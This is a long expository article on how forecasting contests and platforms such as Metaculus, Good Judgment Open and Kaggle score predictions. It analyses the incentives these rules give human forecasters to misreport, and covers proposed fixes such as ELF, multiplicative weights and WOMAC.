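Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a change intended to reward people for being right for as much of the time as possible, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". Today, Metaculus scores count every missing day as zero, so anyone who expects to score above zero on the first day has a reason to start then. In the site's example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

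Cultivate's relative score also counts missing days as zero, so an accurate early forecast earns more than an accurate late one. Schuler and colleagues object that an early mistake also brings a larger penalty than a late one. In their example, someone who forecasts 25% on both days before an event happens gets a penalty of 0.5, while someone who makes the same forecast only on the second day gets 0.25. They consider the late mistake worse because the forecaster had more information by then.

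Their proposed "Quality Score" gives later days more weight and assigns the worst possible Brier score, 2 on the doubled scale, to every day without a forecast. This would encourage people to start early, but it could also rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one who started later. On a two-day question, someone who entered 50% on both days would score 0.5, while someone who waited until the second day and gave 75% to the correct outcome would score 0.90 (lower is better).

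Forecasters also have to consider whether they can withdraw from a question later. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), users could not, so a neglected forecast went on being scored. That made answering less attractive to anyone who might be too busy to update. By 2024, RAND let people quit a question, keeping the scores they already had and receiving none for the remaining days.

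Under a relative score, someone who spots a mistake in the crowd's forecast gains points every day until the crowd corrects it, so they have an incentive to enter a forecast at once but keep their reasoning private. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 16% or less of the questions they answered. The figures don't show how often they would have commented without the incentive, but one top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." BenRoesch agreed that the incentive exists, but pointed out that everyone on Cultivate's sites can see the forecast itself, so it would be hard to give a misleading explanation alongside an honest probability.

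### Questions that can end early

A question such as "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" can resolve Yes in any week but No only at the end of the year. Sempere and Lawsen showed that the scoring on Good Judgment Open and other Cultivate sites gave forecasters a reason to misreport on such questions, even if they had no interest in prizes or rivals.

The sites averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the days until the question resolved. On a question due to run for a year, forecasts from the first two weeks therefore determined the whole score if the question resolved Yes after two weeks, but only 1/26 of it if the question ran the full year.

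To find the best report, suppose that an event has probability t of happening at the end of the first fraction f of the question's scheduled lifetime, and otherwise won't happen at all. The forecaster reports r until then and, if the event hasn't happened, 0% for the rest of the time. The expected Brier score is

t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)f r²

which is lowest when

r = t / (t + (1 − t)f)

An honest forecaster would report t. But if t is 10% and f is 2/52, the best report is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%. Reporting 74% instead of 10% reduces the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. The rule in effect multiplies the odds by 26, from 1:9 to 26:9.

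Sempere and Lawsen also consider a 1% chance that an event happens on the first day of a two-year question. The best report is about 88%. They give 99.86% because they mistakenly put 1 into the formula in place of 0.01. The best report does approach 100% as f shrinks, as they say, but for a forecaster who believed 1%, the question would have to last about 54 years before the best report reached 99.5%.

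In most real questions the risk is spread over time, which makes the distortion smaller. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and a forecaster thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening, with each day equally likely. If it happens on day k, each day up to then counts for 1/k of the score instead of 1/100. Adding up these weights gives a best report of 37% on the first day, when the honest one is 10%. Halfway through, the best report is about 7% and the honest one about 5%. By the last day they are the same. The high early probabilities on the question about Thailand's prime minister fit this pattern, but forecasters may have overestimated the chance that he would leave.

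The remedy is to fix the weight of each day in advance. Metaculus calls this score truncation. If a question resolves before its scheduled close, the remaining days count as zero in the average. In the example above, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whichever way the question resolves. The part of the expected score that depends on r becomes

f[t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)r²]

which is just the ordinary Brier score multiplied by a constant, and the best report is t again.

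Truncation works well only if zero is a neutral score. On Metaculus, zero means no better than the benchmark, but a raw Brier score of zero is perfect, so truncation would make questions that ended early look easy and encourage people to seek them out. Subtracting the crowd's score from the forecaster's avoids this problem.

Truncation is unpopular with people who have just made a good forecast. Someone who said 80% would normally get a Baseline score of +68 for a Yes, but gets only about +7 if the question ends a tenth of the way through. According to Sempere and Lawsen, this surprised new users so often that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ. The *Predict Scoring FAQ* of Cleaning the Glass, a basketball site, describes a simpler way to present the same idea. The site compares each user with the crowd for every hour a question is open and adds up the points at a fixed rate, so a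 short question obviously offers fewer points.

Cultivate's faulty rule no longer affects CSET-Foretell or its successors, because RAND has shut down the last of them. It is less clear whether Good Judgment Open has corrected the rule. Schuler and colleagues in 2020 and Sempere and Lawsen in 2021 both described a score that divides by the number of days a question was actually open. The later FAQs for INFER and RAND, which also used Cultivate's software, mention relative Brier scores but no correction for early resolution.

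### What the flaw implies about the Good Judgment Project

The IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won had the same flaw. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem from an unpublished paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy. The project had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but other participants voted not to fix it. The company added that its superforecasters' private platform uses a proper scoring rule.

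If the project chose to extremize its aggregate because doing so performed well under the faulty rule, part of that success may come from the fault. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of a question's lifetime and can't happen after that. Reporting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score under the faulty rule from 0.168 to 0.15, but worsens the expected ordinary Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2625.

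Sempere and Lawsen conclude only that some published findings about extremizing might not hold under a proper score, and they guess that the effect is small. They do not attribute the project's win to the flaw. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team, so even an unfair advantage of 10% to 20% would not account for the win.

Another reason to expect a small effect is that the flaw rewards moving a forecast towards whichever outcome could end the question early, while extremizing moves it towards whichever outcome is more likely. In the 60% example, these are the same outcome. But in the example with a 10% chance of an early Yes, the faulty rule rewards raising the forecast to 74%, while extremizing would lower it towards zero. An algorithm that extremized every forecast would therefore gain on some questions and lose on others.

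The developer BenRoesch reports that basic extremizing also improved the crowd forecasts' Brier scores on Cultivate's sites, even when forecasters could see the crowd's forecast. This supports extremizing, but BenRoesch doesn't say whether those scores used the same faulty time-weighting. Rescoring the old aggregates with fixed daily weights would show how much of the improvement remains.

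## Contest designs meant to make honesty the best strategy

When only first place pays, a tiny difference in score can decide who wins, and forecasters can gain by misreporting. Designers have tried two remedies. One makes an entrant's chance of winning rise steadily with their score, so the best way to pursue the prize is to aim for the best expected score. The other reduces the effect of luck on the scores.

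### Paying forecasters for beating the average

The first remedy developed from a payment scheme proposed by Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Each forecaster is paid their own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose Ana gives an event a 90% chance, Ben 70% and Cleo 40%, and the organiser scores each forecast as one minus its Brier score, so that higher is better. If the event happens, they score 0.99, 0.91 and 0.64. Ana's rivals average 0.775, so she receives $0.215. Ben receives $0.095, and Cleo pays $0.31. The payments always add up to zero, which is why *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, a later paper on the scheme, calls it self-financing.

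Metaculus's Peer score has the same form but uses log scores instead of Brier scores. Both stay proper because Ben's report can't change the average subtracted from his score. Honesty is best even if he thinks Ana is better informed, because he then expects a larger subtraction whatever he reports.

Forecasters' willingness to join depends on how much they trust their own forecasts. If Ben is sure of his 70%, he expects to gain the average squared distance between his forecast and his rivals', which is $0.065 here. Ana and Cleo also expect a profit, based on their own beliefs. But a forecaster who suspects that the others know more may expect to lose money and stay away.

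### ELF: turning scores into lottery odds

Most organisers prefer to award one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single prize costs less to administer and attracts more attention, and they doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have become so famous without the prospect of winning $1,000,000. Their mechanism, ELF (short for Event Lotteries Forecasting), keeps Kilgour and Gerchak's formula but pays in chances of winning:

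1. After an event resolves, the organiser gives each of the n entrants a score between 0 and 1.
2. Everyone starts with a 1/n chance of winning that event. The organiser then adjusts it: chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).
3. The organiser draws one winner for the event, using those chances.
4. The entrant who has won the most draws at the end takes the prize, with ties broken at random.

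(The journal version of the paper renames this procedure I-ELF and uses "ELF" for a simpler one with a single draw. Later researchers kept the original name.)

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, one event works out as follows.

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Chance of winning the draw | Score if it doesn't | Chance of winning the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.99 | 40.5% | 0.19 | 17.2% |
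| Ben | 70% | 0.91 | 36.5% | 0.51 | 33.2% |
| Cleo | 40% | 0.64 | 23.0% | 0.84 | 49.7% |

In an ordinary contest, Ben would have no chance of winning with an honest report, because Ana wins if the event happens and Cleo wins if it doesn't. Reporting 95% would raise his chance from zero to 70%. Under ELF, his honest report gives him a 35.5% chance by his own estimate, and reporting 95% would lower it to 33.4%.

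Dividing each score by the total would be a simpler way to turn scores into chances of winning, but Witkowski and colleagues show that it rewards lying. If two forecasters both believe 90%, one of them can raise their chance of winning from 50% to 50.9% by reporting 80%. When the unlikely outcome occurs, both scores are low, so the total is small and each extra hundredth of a point adds more to a forecaster's chance of winning. Forecasters therefore shift their reports towards the unlikely outcome. Subtracting the other forecasters' average score avoids this because a hundredth of a point then adds the same chance whichever outcome occurs.

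The lottery is unavoidable if honesty must always be strictly better than any alternative. In a contest without randomness, once the rivals' reports are fixed, Ben's report determines only which outcomes make him win. There are finitely many possible sets of winning outcomes but infinitely many probabilities he might believe, so some different reports must have exactly the same consequences. If Ben's honest report is one of them, it can't be strictly better than the others.

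Honesty remains the best strategy when there are many events. Suppose every draw but one is settled. If Ben is two wins behind someone, or two ahead of everyone, the last draw can't affect him. If he is one behind, he needs to win it. If he is level or one ahead, he also wants certain rivals not to win it. A higher score helps with both, since it raises his own chance and lowers every rival's equally. So whenever the last draw matters, he wants the highest expected score. Gambling on an extreme score gains him nothing, because he can win at most one draw per event.

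ELF needs a score with a lower limit, because a forecaster's chance of winning can't fall below zero. The log score has no lower limit unless a site restricts extreme forecasts, as Metaculus does. Such a site could rescale its log scores to work with ELF.

### When one event tells you about another

The argument for many events assumes what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence, which means that learning one event's outcome and her rivals' reports on it would not change what a forecaster believes about the outcome of any other event or her rivals' reports on that event. She may still believe that her rivals know more than she does.

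Their earlier paper shows how a forecaster can otherwise gain by lying. Two forecasters predict a long list of events, with an 80% chance that all of them happen and a 20% chance that none do. If both report 80% for every event, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize. If one reports 100% for every event instead, and the events happen, that forecaster has a 52% chance of winning each draw and, over a long enough list, will almost certainly win the most draws. Reporting 100% therefore raises the forecaster's chance of winning the prize from 50% to nearly 80%.

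The list has to be very long, though. With 100 such events the liar's chance is only about 52%, and it reaches 78% only with about 2,500. Witkowski and colleagues leave open whether milder correlations do proportionately less harm. Real contests have such correlations. In Kaggle's basketball contest, for instance, the result of a team's first game is evidence about how it will do in the next.

The single-draw version doesn't need the assumption. The organiser averages each entrant's chances over all the events and draws one winner, so honesty is the best strategy even if the events are linked. But adding events does little to help find the best forecaster. If one of two entrants says 50% on a series of coin tosses and the other says 100% every time, the first has a 62.5% chance of winning, however long the series is.

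### The cost in accuracy

ELF keeps forecasters' chances of winning close together. Suppose only Ana and Cleo enter, and Ana knows that the true probability of the event is 90%. She would win an ordinary one-event contest 90% of the time, but the ELF draw only 62.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, for two forecasters and one event, no contest of a fairly general kind that makes honesty the best strategy can favour the better forecaster more strongly than ELF does without sometimes favouring the worse one.

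The problem gets worse as the number of entrants, n, grows, because no entrant's chance of winning a draw can exceed 2/n. If one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are certain and wrong every time, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each draw, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has won two draws on average, but the luckiest of the others has typically won four, so the perfect forecaster takes the prize less than one time in ten.

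Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, worked out how many events a contest needs to reliably pick one of the best of n forecasters. For ELF, the number grows in proportion to n log n, compared with n² log n in an earlier estimate. If everyone were honest, an ordinary contest would need only about log n events, and no design can need fewer.

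They also proposed a mechanism that needs only about log n events even when entrants are strategic. The organiser adds up each entrant's scores and holds one lottery at the end, in which an entrant's odds are proportional to

exp(η × total score)

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. Computer scientists know this formula as multiplicative weights. When η is small, one question can change an entrant's odds only slightly. As in a close contest between two matched entrants, the chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with the score, so honesty is almost the best strategy. A variant adds random noise to the totals and gives the prize to the highest, with similar results.

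"Almost" means that, whatever the rivals do, an entrant who misreports by more than 4η could improve their chance of winning by moving closer to the truth. An η of 0.0025 therefore limits sensible misreporting to one percentage point. The proof assumes that events are independent, as ELF's does, and that entrants wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' reports. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that entrants may still waste time working out how to exploit the remaining gap, though a smaller η would discourage this.

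By their formulas, the following numbers of events are enough for a 95% chance of picking an entrant whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. Accuracy here is one minus the average squared distance between an entrant's forecasts and the true probabilities.

| Entrants | Ordinary contest, if all were honest | ELF | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
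| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 68 million | 258,000 |

These are upper limits from proofs, and far fewer events might be enough in practice. But the target is also very lenient, since someone who is wrong by 30 percentage points on every question is within 0.1 of perfect. Frongillo and colleagues compare the requirements with Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, which they say had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. That event count is generous, because it includes every possible pairing of 68 teams, while a knockout tournament among 68 teams has only 67 games.

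In a contest of ordinary length, the organiser has to choose between a stronger guarantee of honesty and a better chance of picking the best forecaster. With 100 questions and η at 0.0025, the perfect forecaster beats the 99 hopeless ones 1.3% of the time, barely more often than in a random draw. Raising η to 0.025 increases this to 11%, but the guarantee then allows misreports of up to ten percentage points. The improvement from n log n to log n therefore mostly helps contests with more questions than any human forecaster would answer.

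### WOMAC: scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, take the second approach and try to remove luck from the scores. They start from the premise that a yes/no outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a forecast. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, someone who said 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88. Their mechanism, the "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true probability. If that estimate were 4%, the same forecaster would score 0.0004.

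The estimate comes from the other entrants. To score Ben on a question, the organiser ranks everyone else by Brier score on all the other questions. The average forecast of the top 5% or so on Ben's question becomes the reference, and his penalty is the squared difference between his forecast and the reference. The organiser repeats this for every entrant and question, and the entrant with the lowest total penalty wins, without a lottery.

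Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of old forecasts. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. The other came from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which they narrowed to 58 questions and 304 active users. They drew random sets of 5 to 40 questions, 150 of each size, and scored everyone on them by WOMAC and by the ordinary Brier score. Then they checked which score better predicted people's Brier scores on ten other questions.

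WOMAC did better in both datasets, but its advantage was smaller in IARPA's. Srinivasan and colleagues plot the correlations without stating their values. In the blog's data, the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, as expected if WOMAC works by removing luck. The results were similar whether the reference came from the top 5% or a larger group, and whether the field had 100 people or all 1,683.

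This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently across a whole field, but weaker evidence that it picks better winners. A correlation over hundreds of people can improve just because WOMAC better separates poor forecasters from average ones. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show how forecasters would respond to WOMAC, because they weren't competing under it.

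### Would WOMAC reward honesty or conformity?

Their proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium applies, under certain conditions, to an idealised contest in which the organiser knows the true probability of every event and gives the prize to whoever is closest. The true probability usually lies among the forecasts, and an entrant who moves away from their own best estimate is more likely to move further from the true probability than closer to it. In an ordinary contest, forecasts are judged against the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, so the most extreme forecast on the right side wins.

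The conditions are restrictive. Entrants' errors must be independent and symmetric around the truth. For yes/no events, symmetry requires expressing forecasts as log odds, because errors around a probability of 95% can't be symmetric. Entrants must also start without shared information about the answer. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this realistic because forecasters reason about each question on its own merits. But people who forecast the same election read the same polls, and in the 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, shared information led competitors to exaggerate.

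The claim that WOMAC encourages honesty rests on an argument, not a proof. The theorem that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly best against all possible rivals also applies to WOMAC, because WOMAC picks a winner using only the forecasts and the yes/no outcomes. Honesty could still be an equilibrium, but nobody has shown that it is.

One worry is that entrants will try to guess what their peers will say. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the reference will come from peers whose forecasts proved accurate on the other questions. An entrant can therefore ignore the weaker forecasters and expect the chosen peers to be accurate on this question too.

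This deals with the errors of weak forecasters but not with errors that the strong ones share. Ben minimises his expected penalty by reporting what he expects the reference to be. If he has no idea how the best forecasters' errors differ from his own, that is his own belief. But suppose he has learned something they missed, and knows that an event they put at 30% has a 60% chance. His penalty is 0.09 if he reports 60% and zero if he reports 30%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the honest report would do better by 0.09 on average. WOMAC therefore discourages forecasters from correcting the best of the crowd, especially on a platform where they can see other people's forecasts. An organiser who wants to identify generally skilled people might accept this, but one who wants to hear about overlooked evidence probably shouldn't.

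### Why organisers have kept the ordinary contest

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition had ever used ELF or the mechanism of Frongillo and colleagues. They think randomness is an important reason. Organisers want the same set of forecasts always to produce the same winner, and a lottery can give the prize to someone whose forecasts were clearly worse. WOMAC is meant to avoid this randomness.

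Lotteries also reward people for entering more than once. In a single-draw contest, someone with ten accounts starts with ten chances. Betting schemes can avoid this because people stake their own money, and splitting a stake between accounts needn't bring any advantage. ELF, by contrast, gives every account an equal stake for free. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2015), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, made resistance to duplicate accounts one of four requirements for a betting scheme, and showed that essentially only one design meets them all.

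An organiser willing to divide the prize money could replace the lottery by paying each entrant a share of the pool equal to their average chance under ELF. Honesty would then be best for anyone who wants the most money on average, even if the events are linked. But the 2/n limit would apply to the money, so with 100 entrants and a pool of $10,000, an average forecaster would receive about $100 and a perfect one at most $200. Metaculus also divides its prize pools among entrants, but by a different formula.

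## Simulations, experiments and the entries that won prize contests

The harm done by a prize for the best total score depends on how much an entrant can gain by misreporting and how many entrants try it. Researchers have estimated the gain by simulating thousands of contests. The best records of what people actually do come from Kaggle's basketball contest, where some entrants have explained their methods.

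### A perfect forecaster against 30 rivals

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numeric questions. Entrants submitted a bell-shaped probability distribution for each question and scored higher the more probability they put near the right answer. One entrant knew the exact distribution each answer would be drawn from. The 30 rivals used estimates of its centre and width that were both somewhat wrong.

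The perfect forecaster finishes in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, not much better than the 9.7% everyone would have if places were assigned at random. Misreporting on one of the five questions raises the figure to 16.2%, and misreporting on two raises it to 17.3%.

The best distortion of a single question moved the centre by 50 units, on questions with a typical standard deviation of about 20, and changed the width by 12. Srinivasan and colleagues give a one-question example that shows why such a large move can work. The experts' estimates are close together, and the outcome usually falls well above or well below them. An expert who reports a number just beyond everyone else's on one side will be the closest whenever the outcome falls on that side, which is nearly half the time.

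Sempere and Lawsen ran 5,000 contests for each strategy, so each percentage has a standard error of about half a point. The gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points are too large to be sampling error alone. But Sempere and Lawsen reported the best of a grid of distortions, which favours strategies that had lucky runs. If 1,000 distortions were all useless, the best of them would still appear to gain about 1.6 points. Misreporting therefore probably helps in this contest, but by less than the published figures. The difference between distorting one question and two could easily be noise.

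They also found that the gain from distorting one question is much smaller once a contest has about ten questions. This is partly because each question matters less in a contest of ten than in a contest of five, but an entrant in a longer contest could distort more questions. These tests used only 2,000 runs per strategy, too few to detect a gain of one percentage point.

Another of their simulations had ten yes/no questions and 35 entrants. Ten were skilled and honest, with small random errors. Ten were equally skilled but moved every forecast slightly towards 0% or 100%. Another five skilled entrants changed only their forecast closest to 50%, moving it to 0% or 100% at random. The last ten were unskilled. Over 10,000 runs, the five who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled entrants, those who exaggerated every forecast, and finally the skilled,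 honest entrants.

The single gamble works because skilled forecasters' scores are close together. Guessing right on a 50-50 question improves a total Brier score by 0.25. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, a skilled forecaster's small errors typically move their total by only about 0.1. The gambler therefore jumps ahead of most of the honest group half the time. Otherwise, a wrong guess worsens the total by 0.75 and the gambler finishes well down the table, which doesn't matter if only the top places count.

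### Are 20 questions enough?

Someone writing for Metaculus replied to these concerns under *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a forum post that makes the same argument. The commenter agreed that prizes for the top few are a problem when a contest has few questions. Paying everyone in proportion to their score would avoid this, the commenter said, but would amount to betting and so run into legal trouble. Metaculus instead planned to include enough questions in each contest to make the chance of winning through extreme positions "vanishingly small", and the commenter thought more than 20 was "probably enough".

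That may be true of an entrant who takes wild positions throughout, but it doesn't follow that 20 questions are enough for accuracy to win. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a contest with 30 questions and 100 entrants, using a version of Metaculus's scoring formula of the time. The perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time. Entrants whose estimates were slightly off-centre, including 20 whom Sempere and Lawsen classed as unskilled, did so about 15% of the time. The unskilled entrants had no strategy and did better than the perfect forecaster because their errors were sometimes lucky.

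### Aldous's paradox

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) showed how far this effect can go when nobody is trying to game the contest. His simulated tournament has 100 yes/no questions, with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, each used ten times. The 300 contestants have typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. On each question, a contestant with a typical error of ten points forecasts ten points too high or too low, at random. The contestant with the lowest total squared error wins.

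The winner is most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never win. Yet the 100th contestant has a typical error of about ten points, and a perfect forecaster beats such a person head-to-head 87% of the time.

Aldous explains the apparent contradiction with a tournament of 100 coin tosses. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects a score of 26, which is worse, but the score varies by about one point either way, so this person has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With hundreds of such people in the field, a few will score around 23. The best forecasters can't match this, because they all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score.

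The paradox depends on the best contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous made everybody less accurate, with typical errors ranging from 10 to 40 points or from 15 to 45, the chance of winning fell with each step down the accuracy ranking. Even then, the winners came from further down the ranking than most people would expect.

He also points out that his contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. When 200 people share most of their errors, there are far fewer separate chances for one of them to get lucky, so the effect should be weaker in real contests.

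Aldous suggests that the Good Judgment Project's practice of promoting each year's top performers deserves some scrutiny for this reason. But the project promoted a group rather than a single winner, and he quotes its finding that the group stayed accurate for two more years across hundreds of questions. A group chosen mainly by luck would have fallen back towards the average.

The paradox also means that a winning entry with forecasts far from the truth doesn't prove that the entrant gambled, because an honest forecaster with lucky errors could have produced it.

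### When rivals add noise, and when they exaggerate

*To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* describes a similar simulation, which an entrant in Kaggle's 2016 basketball contest ran to decide whether to gamble. The real contest covered 63 games, used a log score and paid $10,000 for first place, with smaller prizes down to fifth. The simulation had 900 competitors who all knew the true odds of every game. Their forecasts equaled those odds plus random noise, which ranged from none for the first competitor to a standard deviation of 36 percentage points for the last.

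The competitors with the least noise had the best average finishing position. But the 88 most accurate, whose added noise was at most about 3.5 points, won no money in 700 simulated contests.

The result changed when the competitors exaggerated instead, each moving every forecast towards 0% or 100% by a different amount. The honest competitor then won the most, an average of $5,057 out of the $25,000 that the simulation paid out each time. Because all the others had exaggerated, the honest entry stood out as the most cautious in the field, and it did best whenever there were more upsets than usual.

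Whether exaggerating helps therefore depends on what rivals submit, which is an assumption in any simulation. Simulations can show which strategies would help against a given field, but not whether real entrants behave that way.

The winners of Kaggle's first basketball contest, in 2014, avoided part of this problem by testing their entries against the 433 real ones. They simulated the tournament 10,000 times, assuming that one of their own two entries had every probability exactly right. That entry came first 12% to 16% of the time, depending on which one they assumed was correct, and reached the top ten slightly less than half the time. A perfect forecaster in this field would therefore lose most contests, but would be at least 50 times as likely to win as an entry picked at random. Accuracy improved the chance of winning much more here than in Aldous's first simulation, probably because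 the real entries were further from the truth and shared many of their errors. However, these results depended on the assumption that one of the winners' entries was correct. When they used the median of all the entries as the truth instead, each of their own came first less than 1% of the time.

### What Kaggle's entrants did

Monroe and colleagues write that contest winners have repeatedly reported more extreme probabilities to improve their chances, and cite an interview with the winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest. That winner, the statistician Andrew Landgraf, beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle.

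Landgraf chose his entries strategically. In interview passages reproduced in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he explains that he built one model of the games and another of his competitors' entries, based on the entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and its leaderboard 10,000 times. Contestants could submit two entries and the top five places won prizes, so he looked for the pair that most often put him in the top five. He estimated that this pair gave him a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his best forecasts.

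Some of Landgraf's gain probably came from having a second entry. Two entries with a 15% chance each could have up to a 30% chance between them if they rarely succeeded together, so the figures don't show how much he gained by departing from his best forecasts. These passages also don't describe him forcing any game to 0% or 100%. He drew his candidate entries from the range of probabilities that were plausible under his model. His win is good evidence that a skilled entrant will aim for the prize instead of the best expected score, but weak evidence for extremizing in particular.

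The 2014 winners don't seem to have gambled. Each of their entries was a weighted average of two models, one based on betting-market point spreads and the other on team statistics. One entry won, and the other would have come fourth.

A clearer attempt at extremizing failed in 2015. Juho Kokkala took a publicly shared set of forecasts called "Steal This Entry" and raised Kentucky's chances to 100%. The unaltered version finished 42nd. *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016) estimates that Kokkala would probably have finished in the top two, and won money, if Kentucky had kept winning. But Kentucky lost, and under a log score one failed forecast of 100% is enough to ruin an entry.

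A rough calculation shows why such a bet can still be worth making. Suppose an entrant raises a few forecasts to 100% and all of them come true. The total log score improves by

ln(1/q)

where q is the chance that all the bets succeed, according to the entrant's original forecasts. In 2015 the winner's average penalty per game was 0.439 and the median team's was 0.489. Over 63 games the gap comes to 3.15, so a median team could have closed it with a set of bets that had a 4% chance of succeeding. In a field of 341 teams, that is about 15 times an equal share of the chance to win. The true advantage would be smaller, because the leader might gain from the same results and other gamblers might be lucky at the same time.

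It is hard to say how many people did this. A team that finished 79th in 2015 reported that most top teams and most bottom teams had adjusted a few games by hand. Gambling would produce that pattern, but this is one team's impression, and the team gave no figure for the middle of the table. Kaggle could get a better count by searching its files for people whose two entries match except in a few games set close to 0% or 100%.

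Prizewinners' accounts can't show how common or effective gambling is, because prizewinners are a selected sample. If 30 entrants each make a bet with a one-in-ten chance, about three will succeed, and they may take most of the prizes. Interviews with the winners would overstate both how common gambling is and how well it works, because they would leave out the entrants whose bets failed.

A commenter on the 2016 post described picking strategically in a different kind of contest, where people pick winners instead of giving probabilities. The commenter's model gave Kentucky the better chance of beating Arizona in the final, but the commenter picked Arizona because, if Kentucky won, someone else who had picked Kentucky and done better in the earlier rounds might still have finished ahead.

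Kaggle had changed to the Brier score by 2026, which greatly reduces the penalty for a failed gamble. With 63 men's and 63 women's games counting equally, changing an honest 50% to 100% worsens the final score by about 0.006 if the team loses and improves it by 0.002 if the team wins. No single game can change the score by more than 0.008. LaRock's unadjusted entry finished 21st with a score of 0.1204. LaRock reports that the tenth-placed entrant ran each model from six random starting points and averaged the results, which removes noise instead of adding it. An honest entry can evidently finish near the top, but these results don't show whether honesty gives the best chance of coming first.

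Monroe and colleagues also cite the Astral Codex Ten blog's report on its 2022 contest as evidence that skilled forecasters extremize. They don't say how many forecasters did so or by how much, so the citation adds little to the Kaggle record.

### Testing the payment rule directly

The most direct test would be to randomly assign forecasters to two groups, ask both the same questions, and pay one group by rank and the other by a proper score. If the group paid by rank gave more extreme probabilities, the payment rule would be the likely cause. Simulations can't provide this evidence because the researcher decides how the entrants behave. Contest records can't either, because nobody knows what the entrants would have said under another rule.

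*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction markets with prediction polls, where people state probabilities. Markets and polls differ in much more than how they pay, so a difference in accuracy between them wouldn't show the effect of a prize for first place.

Experimenters would detect exaggeration much more easily than the harm it does to accuracy. Suppose that payment by rank leads people to say 80% when they believe 70%. The ten-percentage-point change would soon be clear from the forecasts. But if 70% is correct, the exaggeration worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average, and the standard deviation of the effect on a single question is about nine times as large. Experimenters would need around 340 independent questions for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. They could avoid the wait by asking about draws from an urn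 with known contents, because they could then calculate the expected loss from each report.

The results might not carry over to large public contests. Laboratory prizes are usually small, and someone competing for $20 may not bother to model the other entrants as Landgraf did. An experiment with small prizes could therefore show little exaggeration even if serious competitors exaggerate a great deal when competing for $10,000 or a professional reputation.

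## Economic forecasters: evidence of herding and of standing out on purpose

Economists and stock analysts have published forecasts under their own names for decades, so researchers can follow the same people through good years and bad. A reputation for being right earns these forecasters jobs, clients and press coverage rather than points from a scoring formula, and these incentives may reward something other than accuracy.

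*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes the publicity that accurate forecasters could receive. *Business Week* published a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner for its winner. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast. Reporters had little reason to name the economists who did worst, since the surveys relied on volunteers. Economists could therefore win fame with a bold forecast without risking much embarrassment if it was wrong.

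### Looking well informed and coming first

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model two motives that forecasters may have. Wanting clients to think them well informed pulls their forecasts towards what everybody already expects, while competing to be the most accurate pushes their forecasts away from it.

Suppose public data suggest that the economy will grow by 2% next year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An economist's own research points to 4%, and its errors also have a standard deviation of one point. All the uncertainty follows the normal distribution. Her best forecast is a weighted average of the two figures, and the weight on her research is

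τ/(τ + ν)

where τ is the precision of her research (one over the variance of its errors) and ν is the precision of the public information. The two are equal here, so the weight is one half and her honest forecast is 3%.

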